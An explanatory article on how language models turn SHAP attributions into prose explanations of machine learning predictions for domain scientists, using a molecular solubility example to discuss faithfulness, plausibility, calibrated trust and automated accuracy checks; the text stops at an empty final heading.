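# Narrative explanations of machine learning outputs for domain scientists

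## What does a scientist need to know about a model's prediction?

A narrative explanation is connected prose that gives the reasons why a machine learning model produced a particular output. A large language model, which is trained on text and can write and answer questions in ordinary language, usually writes the explanation from a numerical one that other software has already computed. The readers considered here are domain scientists, who are expert in the phenomenon a model predicts but not necessarily in machine learning. A chemist can use a model to predict how well a molecule will dissolve, whether it will pass from the blood into the brain, or what it will smell like. *A Perspective on Explanations of Molecular Prediction Models* (Wellawatte, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) points out that chemists can be sceptical about basing decisions on such models, because the predictions come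 without reasons.

Suppose a medicinal chemist has designed a new molecule. Her assay needs it dissolved in water at 100 micromolar, and making a sample will take her two weeks. A model predicts a log solubility of −3.8. Log solubility is the base-10 logarithm of the highest concentration that will dissolve, in moles per litre, so −3.8 is about 160 micromolar. The predicted solubility is high enough for the assay, but not by much.

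Whether "not by much" is enough depends on how far off such models tend to be. *Effect of Data Quality and Data Quantity* tested two solubility models on 79 drug-like molecules and found typical (root-mean-square) errors of 0.74 and 0.72 log units, with fewer than half the predictions landing within half a unit of the measured value. An error of 0.7 in either direction stretches 160 micromolar into a range from roughly 30 to 800. The bare number does not settle whether to spend the two weeks, and the chemist will want to know more. There are three different things she might ask:

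- What did the model compute? Which features of this molecule moved the output, in which direction and by how much?
- How does the phenomenon work? Why do molecules of this kind dissolve well or badly?
- Does this prediction deserve belief? How likely is it that −3.8 is close enough to the truth for the decision at hand?

These questions are easy to confuse, because a good answer to any of them feels like progress on all of them. Wellawatte and colleagues distinguish a justification, which is evidence that a prediction is trustworthy, such as the model's error on test data, from an explanation, which describes why the model made a certain prediction. They call an explanation faithful if it agrees with the model, and correct if it agrees with the known or hypothesised physical mechanism.

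Regulators made similar distinctions long before language models wrote explanations. The member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) for models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure. The principles include an unambiguous algorithm and a mechanistic interpretation as separate items, along with measures of how well the model predicts and a "domain of applicability", the range of substances where users should expect the model to work. OECD (2023) later added separate checklists for assessing a model and for assessing a single prediction, which is sensible because a model with a good overall record can still fail on a particular molecule.

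The chemist's reasons to believe a prediction therefore come mostly from outside the computation. She would want to know the model's error on molecules like hers, and to have some sign of whether hers is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model was trained on. The model's confidence scores can also help if they separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows in a mathematical model of advice-taking that a less accurate system can sometimes help a person more than a more accurate one, if its confidence scores make that separation better.

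She would also want to know how reliable the measurements are, and the literature disagrees about this. *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty* cites variability between laboratories of 0.5 to 1 log units and found a root-mean-square disagreement of 0.75 in its own data, though from only 34 solutions. *SC3* (2026), a solubility benchmark covering many solvents, puts the average disagreement for water at 0.11 and treats the often-quoted 0.6 to 0.8 as close to a worst case. Part of the gap arises because root-mean-square figures give heavy weight to a few large disagreements. If laboratories usually agree to within 0.1, most of a 0.7 error comes from the model, and the chemist can reasonably hope for a better model.

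### Attributions

Most of the narratives in this literature start from an attribution, a set of numbers that measure how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. The dominant method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and an average one.

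The idea is to reveal the molecule's features to the model one at a time and record how the expected output changes at each step. Since the size of each change can depend on what the model already "knows", SHAP averages over every possible order of revealing them. For a feature $i$ out of the full set $F$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

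where $S$ runs over the subsets of features that leave out $i$, and $f_x(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ have their actual values for this molecule. The bracket is the change that comes from adding feature $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

The resulting SHAP values have an additive property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

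$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i} \phi_i$$

The term $\phi_0$ is the base value, the model's average output when no feature values are known. Lundberg and Lee also proved that only one additive attribution satisfies local accuracy and two further conditions. A missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

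For the chemist's molecule, an invented example with only three features, the sum looks like this.

| | SHAP value | Running total (log solubility) |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | −3.0 |
| Aromatic rings | −0.9 | −3.9 |
| Molecular weight | −0.5 | −4.4 |
| Hydroxyl group | +0.6 | −3.8 |

The −0.9 for aromatic rings is an average. Extra rings make a molecule heavier, so the two features provide some of the same information. Suppose learning about the rings lowers the expected output by 1.1 if the weight is unknown, but by only 0.7 if the weight is known. Rings come before weight in half of the orderings and after it in the other half, so the average is −0.9. Similarly, the −0.5 for weight could be the average of −0.7 and −0.3. The hydroxyl group adds 0.6 in every ordering.

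The numbers are exact in that they always sum to the prediction, but they depend on choices that the chemist may never see. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the main families of attribution methods and concludes that all of them make assumptions. It cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

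The choice of reference alone can reverse an explanation. The base value of −3.0 depends on which molecules the model's developers averaged over. *Effect of Data Quality and Data Quantity* drew its test set from 100 drug-like molecules with a mean log solubility of −4.03. If the developers had used those 100 molecules as the reference, the base value would be near −4.0 and the contributions would have to sum to about +0.2 instead of −0.8. The narrative would then have to explain why this compound is more soluble than average instead of less, even though the model, the molecule and the prediction were unchanged.

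### The model and the molecule

A second choice is how to treat correlated features, and it bears directly on the difference between what the model computed and how the phenomenon works. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) compares two methods of treating features that have not yet been revealed. The "interventional" method breaks the statistical link between revealed and unrevealed features, so only features the model uses can receive credit. The "observational" method keeps the link, so credit spreads across correlated features. Body mass index was not included in a linear model of five-year mortality fitted to health survey data on 25,535 people, so it got no credit under the interventional method. The observational method did give it credit, because it correlates with features that were in the model.

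That is an error if the aim is to describe the model. Chen and colleagues tested this with a model of loan default. When simulated applicants changed the features that the interventional values ranked highest, their predicted risk fell much faster than when they followed the observational ranking. The researchers also took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and checked which ranking found more of the 40. The observational ranking did better. The model, a type of regression that keeps few features, had picked some genes and left out others correlated with them, and a biologist choosing genes for further tests would want to know about both. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from linear models and a simulated response, but the better attribution does seem to depend on whether the reader wants to learn about the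 model or the cell.

Other papers make the same distinction. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) separates a feature's importance to a model from its importance in nature, and gives examples where scores designed to measure the first fail to measure the second. In *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024) set aside explanations of a model's inner mechanics because they are interested in how models help people understand living systems.

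An attribution can still offer hints about mechanism. In *MolExplain*, Dhararag and Cashman (2026) built a tool that colours the regions of a molecule by their SHAP contributions. Applied to cyclic peptides, it highlighted the methylation of backbone nitrogens, a modification that chemists already knew helps these molecules cross membranes. This match is reassuring about the model but adds nothing to the chemistry. A mismatch would have been hard to interpret, since either the model or the accepted chemistry could have been wrong. Wellawatte and colleagues write that explanations should give insight into the mechanism if the model has correctly learned the relation between input and output, but chemists usually cannot check whether it has. Even an attribution that respects the correlations in the data is not a causal analysis. Sarpong and Commey note that most methods compute associations,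 which can be interpreted as causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and data seldom satisfy.

### Descriptions and narratives

Someone now has to put the table into words. The simplest way is to read it out:

> The model predicts a log solubility of −3.8. The three most important features, with their contributions, are aromatic rings (−0.9), the hydroxyl group (+0.6), and molecular weight (−0.5).

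Researchers in this field call that a description. A narrative of the same prediction could run:

> The predicted solubility of this molecule is below the model's average prediction, mainly because of the aromatic rings, which can stack tightly in a crystal and are hard for water to pull apart. The molecule's weight lowers the estimate further. The hydroxyl group raises the estimate, since it can form hydrogen bonds with water, but it offsets less than half of the combined reduction from the rings and the weight.

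*GraphXAIN* (2024) defines a narrative as a "structured, story-like representation of a model's prediction". In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) break the idea into four properties drawn from linguistics and the social sciences: continuous structure, cause-effect mechanisms, fluency and a varied vocabulary. In their view, a description leaves readers to assemble the story from separate facts, whereas a narrative explains why the model made the prediction.

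They also tried to measure the difference between narratives and descriptions. One test shuffles an explanation's sentences and checks how much harder the text becomes for a language model to predict. In a credit risk example, shuffling raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text) by 52% for the narrative and 40% for the description, so order mattered somewhat more in the narrative. Another test counts causal phrases such as "as a result". Both tests measure form, so a narrative that uses "as a result" to assert a false cause scores as well as one that uses it to assert a true cause.

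This matters because the attribution does not supply a narrative's causal links. In the example above, the ranking of rings over weight comes from the SHAP values, and anyone can check it against the table. The claims about rings stacking in a crystal and hydrogen bonds with water come from the language model's general knowledge of chemistry. *How good is my story?* (2024) calls such additions assumptions, because the underlying explanation contains nothing to check them against. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found that language models sometimes added plausible but false statements to narratives about credit, jobs and education. Neither the ranking nor the chemistry in the solubility narrative helps establish whether the prediction of −3.8 is right.

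### Faithful, plausible and correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find the explanation. A third property, factual correctness, is whether the explanation's statements about the world are true. An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the others, as variations on the chemist's molecule show.

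Suppose a chemist reads a narrative in which molecular weight lowered the prediction most, because larger molecules tend to dissolve less well. She would probably accept this, since the chemistry is a fair generalisation. But the narrative is unfaithful to the model, because the rings contributed −0.9 and the weight only −0.5. If she responds by reducing the weight and keeping the rings, she is acting on an explanation that doesn't match how the model produced its prediction.

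If a badly trained model instead gave the hydroxyl group −0.6, a faithful narrative would report that the group lowered the predicted solubility. The chemist would be suspicious, because hydroxyl groups normally help a molecule dissolve. Her suspicion may be the only sign that the model has learned something odd, and she would miss it if the language model hid the oddity, perhaps by inventing a reason for it.

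The prediction can also be badly wrong even when everything in the narrative is faithful, plausible and true. The molecule might form an unusually stable crystal, which none of the three features captures, and have a real log solubility of −5. That is 10 micromolar, a tenth of what the assay needs.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, since a plausible explanation convinces people of a prediction whether or not the model was correct. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound right over explanations that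 reflect the model's computation.

That last argument concerns language models that explain their own answers. A narrative written from SHAP values is easier to check because readers can compare it with the table of values, which Van den Bulck and colleagues treat as the ground truth for faithfulness. However, a narrative can match the SHAP values perfectly even when those values describe the model poorly because of the choice of reference or the handling of correlated features.

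### Calibrated trust and how to measure it

The chemist must decide whether to act on the prediction. Acting on a model's output is called reliance, which is different from saying that one trusts it. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the model is right and low where the model is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) traces the link between explanation and trust to developers of early recommender systems, who wanted sceptical customers to accept their products and so judged an explanation by whether it raised acceptance. The phrase "appropriate trust" came into common use later, after DARPA, the research agency of the US military, announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016. Davis and colleagues would measure trust only in long studies of real use. They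 recommend giving two randomly chosen groups the same task and the model's output, showing the explanation to only one group, and comparing how well each performs.

Trust ratings cannot replace such a comparison, because a rating measures a single overall attitude and calibration is about differences between cases. Self-reports can also differ from behavior. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Spillner and colleagues in which self-reported trust did not match actual reliance. People can also misjudge how accurate a system is. In one experiment that Davis and colleagues quote, participants expected the system to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%.

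A better measure starts from two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of the model's right outputs that a reader accepts, and the false-alarm rate $FA$ is the share of its wrong outputs that the reader accepts. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers pick a signal out of noise, turns these into two quantities. In the form that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives,

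$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr)$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Sensitivity, $d'$ (read "d-prime"), measures how well the reader tells right outputs from wrong ones, and it is zero for someone who accepts both at the same rate. The criterion $c$ measures the general inclination to accept, with negative values for a reader who accepts readily and positive values for a reluctant one. Both formulas assume that the reader's evidence varies equally for right and wrong outputs. They break down at rates of exactly 0 or 1, where $z$ is infinite.

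*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this scheme to ten data sets with 1,229 people, from dermatologists reading skin images to lay participants judging hotel reviews. It counted acceptance only where the person had first disagreed with the AI, because people who agree with advice that matches their own opinion aren't necessarily relying on it. In those disagreements, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Applying the formulas to these pooled rates gives a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63, which means that people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and markedly reluctant to take advice.

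The reader's confidence is another measure. If the chemist gives a set of predictions an 80% chance of being right, about 80% of them should be right. Lukassen and colleagues, who used language models as stand-ins for non-expert readers, tested whether an explanation raised confidence even in wrong judgements, which is the pattern to worry about. But average confidence can match accuracy even when a reader can't tell good predictions from bad ones, as when someone assigns a 70% chance to every output of a model that is right 70% of the time.

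Suppose, using invented figures, that the chemist judges 100 predictions of whether a molecule falls above or below the concentration her assay needs, and that 70 of them are right. She decides whether to accept each prediction without a narrative, then does the same for a comparable set of 100 with narratives. A decision is correct when she accepts a right prediction or rejects a wrong one.

| | Without a narrative | With a narrative |
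|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 70) | 56 (80%) | 63 (90%) |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 30) | 15 (50%) | 21 (70%) |
| All predictions accepted | 71 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 71 | 72 |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Criterion $c$ | −0.42 | −0.90 |

With the narrative, the chemist agrees with the model on 84 predictions instead of 71, but she makes only one more correct decision. She accepts seven more right predictions and six more wrong ones, and she is slightly worse at telling them apart. The main change is that she is more willing to accept predictions. The narrative would therefore look successful if it were judged by agreement, and a questionnaire would probably record more trust as well. If she had accepted all 100 predictions without reading anything, she would have made 70 correct decisions.

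Whether her extra willingness to accept predictions helps depends on how often the model is right. At the same two pairs of acceptance rates, if the model is right 90 times in 100, the narrative raises the number of correct decisions from 77 to 84. If the model is right only 50 times, the narrative lowers it from 65 to 60. An experiment that reports only decision accuracy can therefore make the same narrative look helpful or harmful, depending on how good the chosen model is. The harm from each kind of error also matters. If a wrong acceptance wastes two weeks of synthesis and a wrong rejection loses only one candidate out of many, six more wrong acceptances can outweigh seven fewer wrong rejections.

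Data from one chemist also could not establish the fall in $d'$ from 0.84 to 0.76. With 30 wrong predictions in each condition, the standard error of each $d'$ is about 0.3, several times the size of the change. Detecting an effect this small requires many readers and many cases in which the model is wrong.

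## How is a prediction turned into a narrative?

Most published systems turn a prediction into a narrative in roughly the same six steps:

1. Train the prediction model and run it on the case in question.
2. Compute an attribution for that prediction, usually with SHAP.
3. Rank the features by the absolute size of their contributions and keep the top few.
4. Add what the numbers lack, such as the meaning of each feature, typical values for comparison, and a sentence on what the model predicts.
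5. Put all of this into a prompt, with instructions on content, length and style, and send it to a language model.
6. Return the language model's text to the reader.

In a recent version, Van den Bulck and colleagues built each prompt from five parts: the data set and target, an explanation of SHAP values, the applicant's profile with the predicted probability and decision threshold, the three features with the largest SHAP values, and the writing task. Once someone has written the template, the process is automatic and cheap. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of writing and grading one narrative at 0.38 cents.

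### What can drop out along the way

A narrative can easily omit the model's typical error, because the model outputs one number and its error is reported separately in test results. In the solubility example, the base value and the SHAP values add up to −3.8 whether the model is usually wrong by 0.1 or by 0.7 log units, so a narrative written from them alone gives no indication of uncertainty.

A language model can only use the error figures if the prompt includes them. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, included them with forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Their worked example gives a range of 150 to 200 kilowatt-hours around a forecast of 175. But that range is based on the forecasting model's average error, so it would be just as wide for a week unlike any in the training data.

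SHAP averages over feature orderings, so its values don't show interactions between features. In the solubility example, the rings and the weight share some information, and the values of −0.9 and −0.5 divide that overlap between them. The overlap can't be recovered from those two numbers, so a language model given nothing else will probably describe two separate causes. Similarly, if a hydroxyl group raised predicted solubility a lot in small molecules and hardly at all in large ones, SHAP would still give it a single value for this molecule.

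The third step drops small contributions. Van den Bulck and colleagues keep three features, while *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) keeps four and allows ten sentences. These limits make the text readable, but twenty features contributing −0.05 each would lower a prediction by 1.0, more than the rings do in the example, and the narrative would mention none of them. The remaining SHAP values also no longer add up to the prediction, so readers lose a useful check. A line giving the combined contribution of the omitted features would restore it.

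The electricity example shows how much of a prediction's explanation a prompt can omit. The base value is 152.00 kilowatt-hours and the five SHAP values in the prompt add 5.35, for a total of 157.35, but the forecast is 175.44. The missing 18.09 is larger than any contribution in the list and presumably comes from four earlier weeks of consumption that the list leaves out. The text still presents last week's consumption, at about +12, as the strongest factor, and a reader cannot tell whether that is right.

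The fourth step adds information, such as an average to compare each feature's value with. A SHAP value shows how much a feature moved the prediction, but not whether the feature's value is high or low, so He and Martens supply each feature's average over all cases. Van den Bulck and colleagues average over only the applicants whom the model would accept. One of their narratives contrasts a 48-month loan with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. An applicant may find that helpful, but SHAP's base value is normally an average that includes rejected applicants, so the narrative mixes two reference points. XpertAI, a system for chemists, also adds information from scientific literature.

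Writing an attribution as prose gives it an order it does not have. Cedro and Martens want a narrative to have a beginning, middle and end. In their example of a credit decision, the model "starts by looking at" the amount requested, and the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back. But a SHAP value averages a feature's contribution over every possible order of the features, so it does not imply that the model considered the amount first. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) lists confusing attribution with causation among the risks of fluent explanations.

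The language model can also copy the numbers wrongly. He and Martens show a narrative about a student that gives 5 instead of 4 for how often the student goes out, reverses the effect of weekend drinking, and swaps the ranks of two features. Some systems now check the text automatically before anyone reads it.

### XAIstories

Much of this procedure goes back to *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, in which Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) called their narratives XAIstories. One type, SHAPstories, starts from SHAP values. The researchers trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on data about football matches, school mathematics results and German loan applications. They then gave GPT-4 a description of the data, an explanation of how SHAP works, the predicted class, and a table of each feature's value and SHAP value.

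The prompt asked for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made the prediction. It limited the story to eight sentences about the most important features and required a summary at the end, partly because a length limit and a summary can make a narrative more persuasive. Persuasiveness is a doubtful aim when a chemist is deciding whether to believe a prediction, because a persuasive story about a wrong prediction does harm.

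GPT-4's prompt also included whether the prediction was correct. This is possible with old data, but the answer isn't known for a molecule that nobody has made. A language model given the outcome could write more confidently about correct predictions than about wrong ones, and it would not have that help in real use.

Martens and colleagues did not pick the best of several outputs, so their examples are informative. Their story about a rejected loan applicant contains two errors that are not obvious without the data table. It says the applicant lives in "their own house", although he rents according to the data, and it describes savings of less than 100 Deutsche Mark as "significant".

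The other type, CFstories, starts from a counterfactual explanation, a minimal change to the input that would alter the model's decision. Martens and colleagues used photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled. A second model divides each photograph into named segments, such as "cloud" or "person". Software blurs a segment and runs the classifier again, and if the label changes, that segment is a counterfactual. GPT-4 receives a written description of the photograph and a sentence stating which segment changed the label.

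In one case, the classifier labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud in the image changed the label. GPT-4's narrative suggests that the cloud might resemble the trail of a launch, but nothing in the procedure tests this explanation.

Counterfactuals could suit chemists well. In an invented example for the solubility model, replacing one aromatic ring with a saturated ring raises the prediction to −3.2. The chemist could make the altered molecule, and anyone can verify the claim about the model by running it again. However, several other changes might work equally well, and a narrative built on one of them leaves out the rest.

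*GraphXAIN* extends the approach to models of graphs, in which data points are nodes joined by links. Its prompt contains the seven most important features and a subgraph of seven nodes. The importance scores show how much a feature mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the prediction, so the language model has to supply that. To explain a high predicted rating for the film *8½*, the language model described low box-office revenue as a possible sign of artistic value. If the predicted rating had been low, it could have described the same revenue as a sign of failure.

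### Setting the style by example

Explingo has two parts: NARRATOR, which writes the narratives, and GRADER, which scores them automatically. NARRATOR gives GPT-4o the SHAP explanation as a list of triples (feature, value, contribution), a note on how to read the list, and a sentence on what the model predicts. With no further guidance, the output is accurate but stiff. For example, a house's living area "contributes significantly to increasing the price by 16382.07 units", where the researchers wanted something closer to "about $16,000".

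Zytek and colleagues concluded that style preferences vary too much for one set of rules. Users instead write three to five sample narratives, which NARRATOR imitates. In the MIT News article *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, Zytek argues that writing examples is easier for users than defining the style they want. The article also reports that errors became more likely as the team added style guidelines.

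Hand-written examples are scarce and may contain mistakes, so the team also used "bootstrapped" examples. A language model wrote these, and the team kept those that GRADER scored 4 out of 4 on accuracy, completeness and fluency and at least 3.5 on conciseness. GRADER then scored narratives written with different mixes of examples, also out of 4.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
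|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 bootstrapped | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |
| 5 hand-written, 5 bootstrapped | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 |

Fluency here means resemblance to the hand-written samples. Accuracy is scored pass or fail, with 4 points for a pass, so a mean of 3.29 means a pass rate of about 82%. A single hand-written example brought the style close to what the user wanted but cut the pass rate from 100% to 82%. Adding three bootstrapped examples raised the pass rate to 95%.

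GRADER both selected the bootstrapped examples and marked the final texts, so part of the recovery may come from NARRATOR learning to match GRADER's marking. GRADER may also have wrongly failed some narratives. On one of the nine data sets, the sample narratives used phrases such as "the larger file size", and no narrative passed in the two best settings, probably because GRADER had no information about typical file sizes. But NARRATOR had none either, so it copied the comparison without data to support it.

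The team also tried a much smaller language model, with 7 billion parameters. It scored 3.91 for fluency but 0.98 for accuracy, so a reader who took its good style as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

NARRATOR keeps only a set number of the largest contributions, which suggests that a narrative still requires choosing how many features to show. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the senior researcher on Explingo, however, told MIT News that researchers have to make this choice with plots but not with natural language. Readers are less likely to notice the choice in prose than in a plot.

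### Two narratives of the same prediction

The chemist's molecule can illustrate how much room the procedure leaves. Here is a poor narrative of the prediction of −3.8:

> This molecule dissolves poorly because it is large and greasy. Its high molecular weight makes it hard for water to surround, and its aromatic rings lower its solubility further. A hydroxyl group helps a little, but not enough to offset these effects, so solubility should be low.

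And here is a better one:

> The model predicts a log solubility of −3.8, about 160 micromolar, compared with an average of −3.0 for its reference molecules. The aromatic rings lower the prediction most (−0.9), followed by molecular weight (−0.5). Extra rings also add weight, so the separate shares of these two features are approximate. The hydroxyl group raises the prediction by 0.6. The model uses no other features. Flat rings often pack tightly in crystals, which could explain their effect, but the model's output does not show this. The model's typical error on test molecules is 0.7 log units, so the true solubility could easily be below 100 micromolar.

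Unlike the better version, the poor version presents the prediction as if someone had measured the molecule. It also puts weight ahead of the rings and plays down the hydroxyl group, which contributes more than weight does. It uses the word "greasy", which is not one of the model's features. Worst for the chemist, "dissolves poorly" hides that the predicted solubility is high enough for her assay.

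The better version separates the chemistry from the attribution, so she can reject the remark about crystals and still accept the rest. It also includes the model's typical error of 0.7, which she can use to estimate the risk. If the errors are roughly normal and centred on zero, the chance of falling short of 100 micromolar is nearly 40%. The overlap and the error figure don't come from the SHAP values, so whoever writes the prompt has to supply both.

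The poor version does well on the properties Cedro and Martens want from a narrative. It flows, gives many causes, and avoids repetition. The better version is longer and drier, and some readers would probably like it less.

### What readers and graders reported

The evidence on these systems is mainly ratings, plus one comprehension test. It measures preference and text quality, but not calibrated trust. Measuring calibrated trust would require readers to accept or reject a mix of right and wrong predictions without knowing which were which. The sample survey page in Martens and colleagues' paper states above the narrative that the prediction is correct.

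In their first survey, 82 lay people recruited online wrote their own explanation of each mislabelled photograph and then compared it with GPT-4's. In 75.4% of cases they found the CFstory at least as convincing as their own. The figure was 66.8% for stories that GPT-4 wrote without seeing the counterfactual. The researchers tested both figures against 50%, which is a lenient benchmark because ties counted as successes. They also excluded people who dismissed the model's output without explanation, some of whom may have been sceptics.

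In two further surveys, 66 lay readers and 36 data scientists answered questions about SHAPstories. The data scientists, who came from the researchers' network, gave most ratings twice, once for their own use and once for a general audience.

| Share who agreed | Lay readers | Data scientists, own use | Data scientists, for a general audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 93.2% | 77.8% | not asked |
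| Easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| More confident of understanding | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
| Faster to understand | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| Would like to use | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

The data scientists thought narratives would be good for other people but were lukewarm about reading them themselves. Five objected that the stories went beyond the facts, and six thought they added little to the SHAP plot. Domain scientists could react either way, since they know less about SHAP than data scientists do and far more about the subject than lay readers. Martens and colleagues did not survey any domain scientists, which they list as a limitation.

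The fourth survey tested understanding by asking 68 lay people four questions about credit decisions, once with a SHAPstory and once with a SHAP plot. When they had to pick the best one-sentence summary of the model's reasons, 83.8% were right with the story and 33.8% with the plot. The difference is large, but the stories end with a summary that nearly gives the answer. When asked how the decision would change if two features changed, 64.7% were right with the story and 48.5% with the plot. The scores for matching a statement to the explanation were 67.6% and 61.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

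For the last question, participants made the credit decision themselves, and they agreed with the model 44.1% of the time in both conditions. So in this small sample, the stories improved people's understanding of the explanation but did not change how often they agreed with the model. It is unknown whether they followed the model in the right cases.

In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) ran a pilot with 20 people recruited online. Each saw 12 explanations of predictions about house prices or student performance, half as narratives and half as bar plots, and rated them from 1 to 5. Narratives scored higher than plots on clarity (4.55 to 3.57) and usefulness (4.54 to 4.07). Twelve participants preferred narratives overall, four preferred plots and the rest had no preference. The design favoured narratives because the researchers had picked the best-rated ones from an earlier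 experiment.

On one item in the pilot, participants rated whether the explanation helped them know when to trust the algorithm. Narratives scored 3.86 and plots 3.09. Like any trust rating, this one records only participants' impressions, although its wording sounds close to calibrated trust.

*GraphXAIN* surveyed 20 machine learning researchers and practitioners, and 19 of them called narratives a useful addition. Narratives alone scored significantly higher than the standard graph explanation on four of eight ratings, which did not include trustworthiness.

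In the factorial study, Lukassen and colleagues varied the forecasting model, the attribution method, the language model and the prompt style to produce 660 texts about electricity use. The texts describe only 12 forecasts, from four models and three weeks. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, graded the texts instead of human readers, scoring each from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay users, relevance to experts, and helpfulness. Lukassen and colleagues, who later tested usefulness separately, summarise the mean scores as 4.0 to 4.8. The averages in the original tables range from 3.90 for texts by Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to 4.66 for texts by DeepSeek-R1, which was also one of the graders.

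The choice of language model mattered far more than anything else. Merging seven drafts into one scored 4.44 and used about seven times as much text as a single plain request, which scored 4.35.

The study also included texts whose prompts contained no attribution, so the writer had no information about how much each feature contributed to the forecast. They averaged 4.24 out of 5, compared with 4.28 both for texts based on SHAP and for those based on LIME, another attribution method. Only relevance to experts improved significantly, from 3.78 to 3.97 with SHAP. One reason the averages were so close is that graders marking accuracy were told not to penalise a text for leaving out information its writer never received.

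## How can one check that a narrative describes the model correctly?

As the electricity study showed, general quality scores do not reliably indicate whether a narrative describes the prediction model correctly. A proper check needs two comparisons. The first compares the narrative with the attribution to see whether the language model reported the numbers correctly, and the second compares the attribution with the prediction model to see whether those numbers describe it correctly. Most published checks make only the first comparison, which requires just the text and a table of attributions.

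### Extracting rank, sign and value

*How good is my story?* automated the comparison with the attribution. A second language model reads the finished narrative and a list of the features and their meanings, but not the SHAP values. For each feature the narrative mentions, it records the feature's rank in importance, the sign of its effect (whether it raised or lowered the output) and its value, if the text gives one. An ordinary program then compares these records with the SHAP table.

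Suppose the chemist's molecule has three aromatic rings, one hydroxyl group and a molecular weight of 310, and a language model writes:

> The model predicts a fairly low solubility, mainly because of the three aromatic rings. The next most important factor is the hydroxyl group, which raises the estimate. The molecular weight of 310, which is modest for a drug, raises it a little further.

The comparison would look like this.

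| | Rank: text / SHAP | Sign: text / SHAP | Value: text / data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aromatic rings | 1 / 1 | − / − | 3 / 3 |
| Hydroxyl group | 2 / 2 | + / + | not stated / 1 |
| Molecular weight | 3 / 3 | **+ / −** | 310 / 310 |

Each accuracy score is the share of recorded items that match, leaving out anything the narrative doesn't state. Here rank accuracy is 3 out of 3, value accuracy is 2 out of 2, and sign accuracy is 2 out of 3. A reader could easily miss the mistake because 310 is modest for a drug, but the SHAP value can still be negative if the model's reference molecules are lighter. If the narrative had included the contributions, the chemist could have caught the error by adding them up, since −3.0 − 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 is −2.8, not −3.8.

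The procedure doesn't check size, so a narrative could call the rings' −0.9 "slight" and pass as long as the order stayed clear. It also can't test the scientific reasons the narrative gives.

To validate the method, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values among the features before GPT-4o wrote 60 narratives, and the check flagged all 60. They then ran it on 60 narratives they had written themselves. It flagged eight, but seven of those contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, which left one false alarm among 53 correct narratives. These results are encouraging, but a single reversed sign, like the one for molecular weight, is a harder test, because a shuffled table usually produces several errors and the check needed to find only one.

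### Error rates

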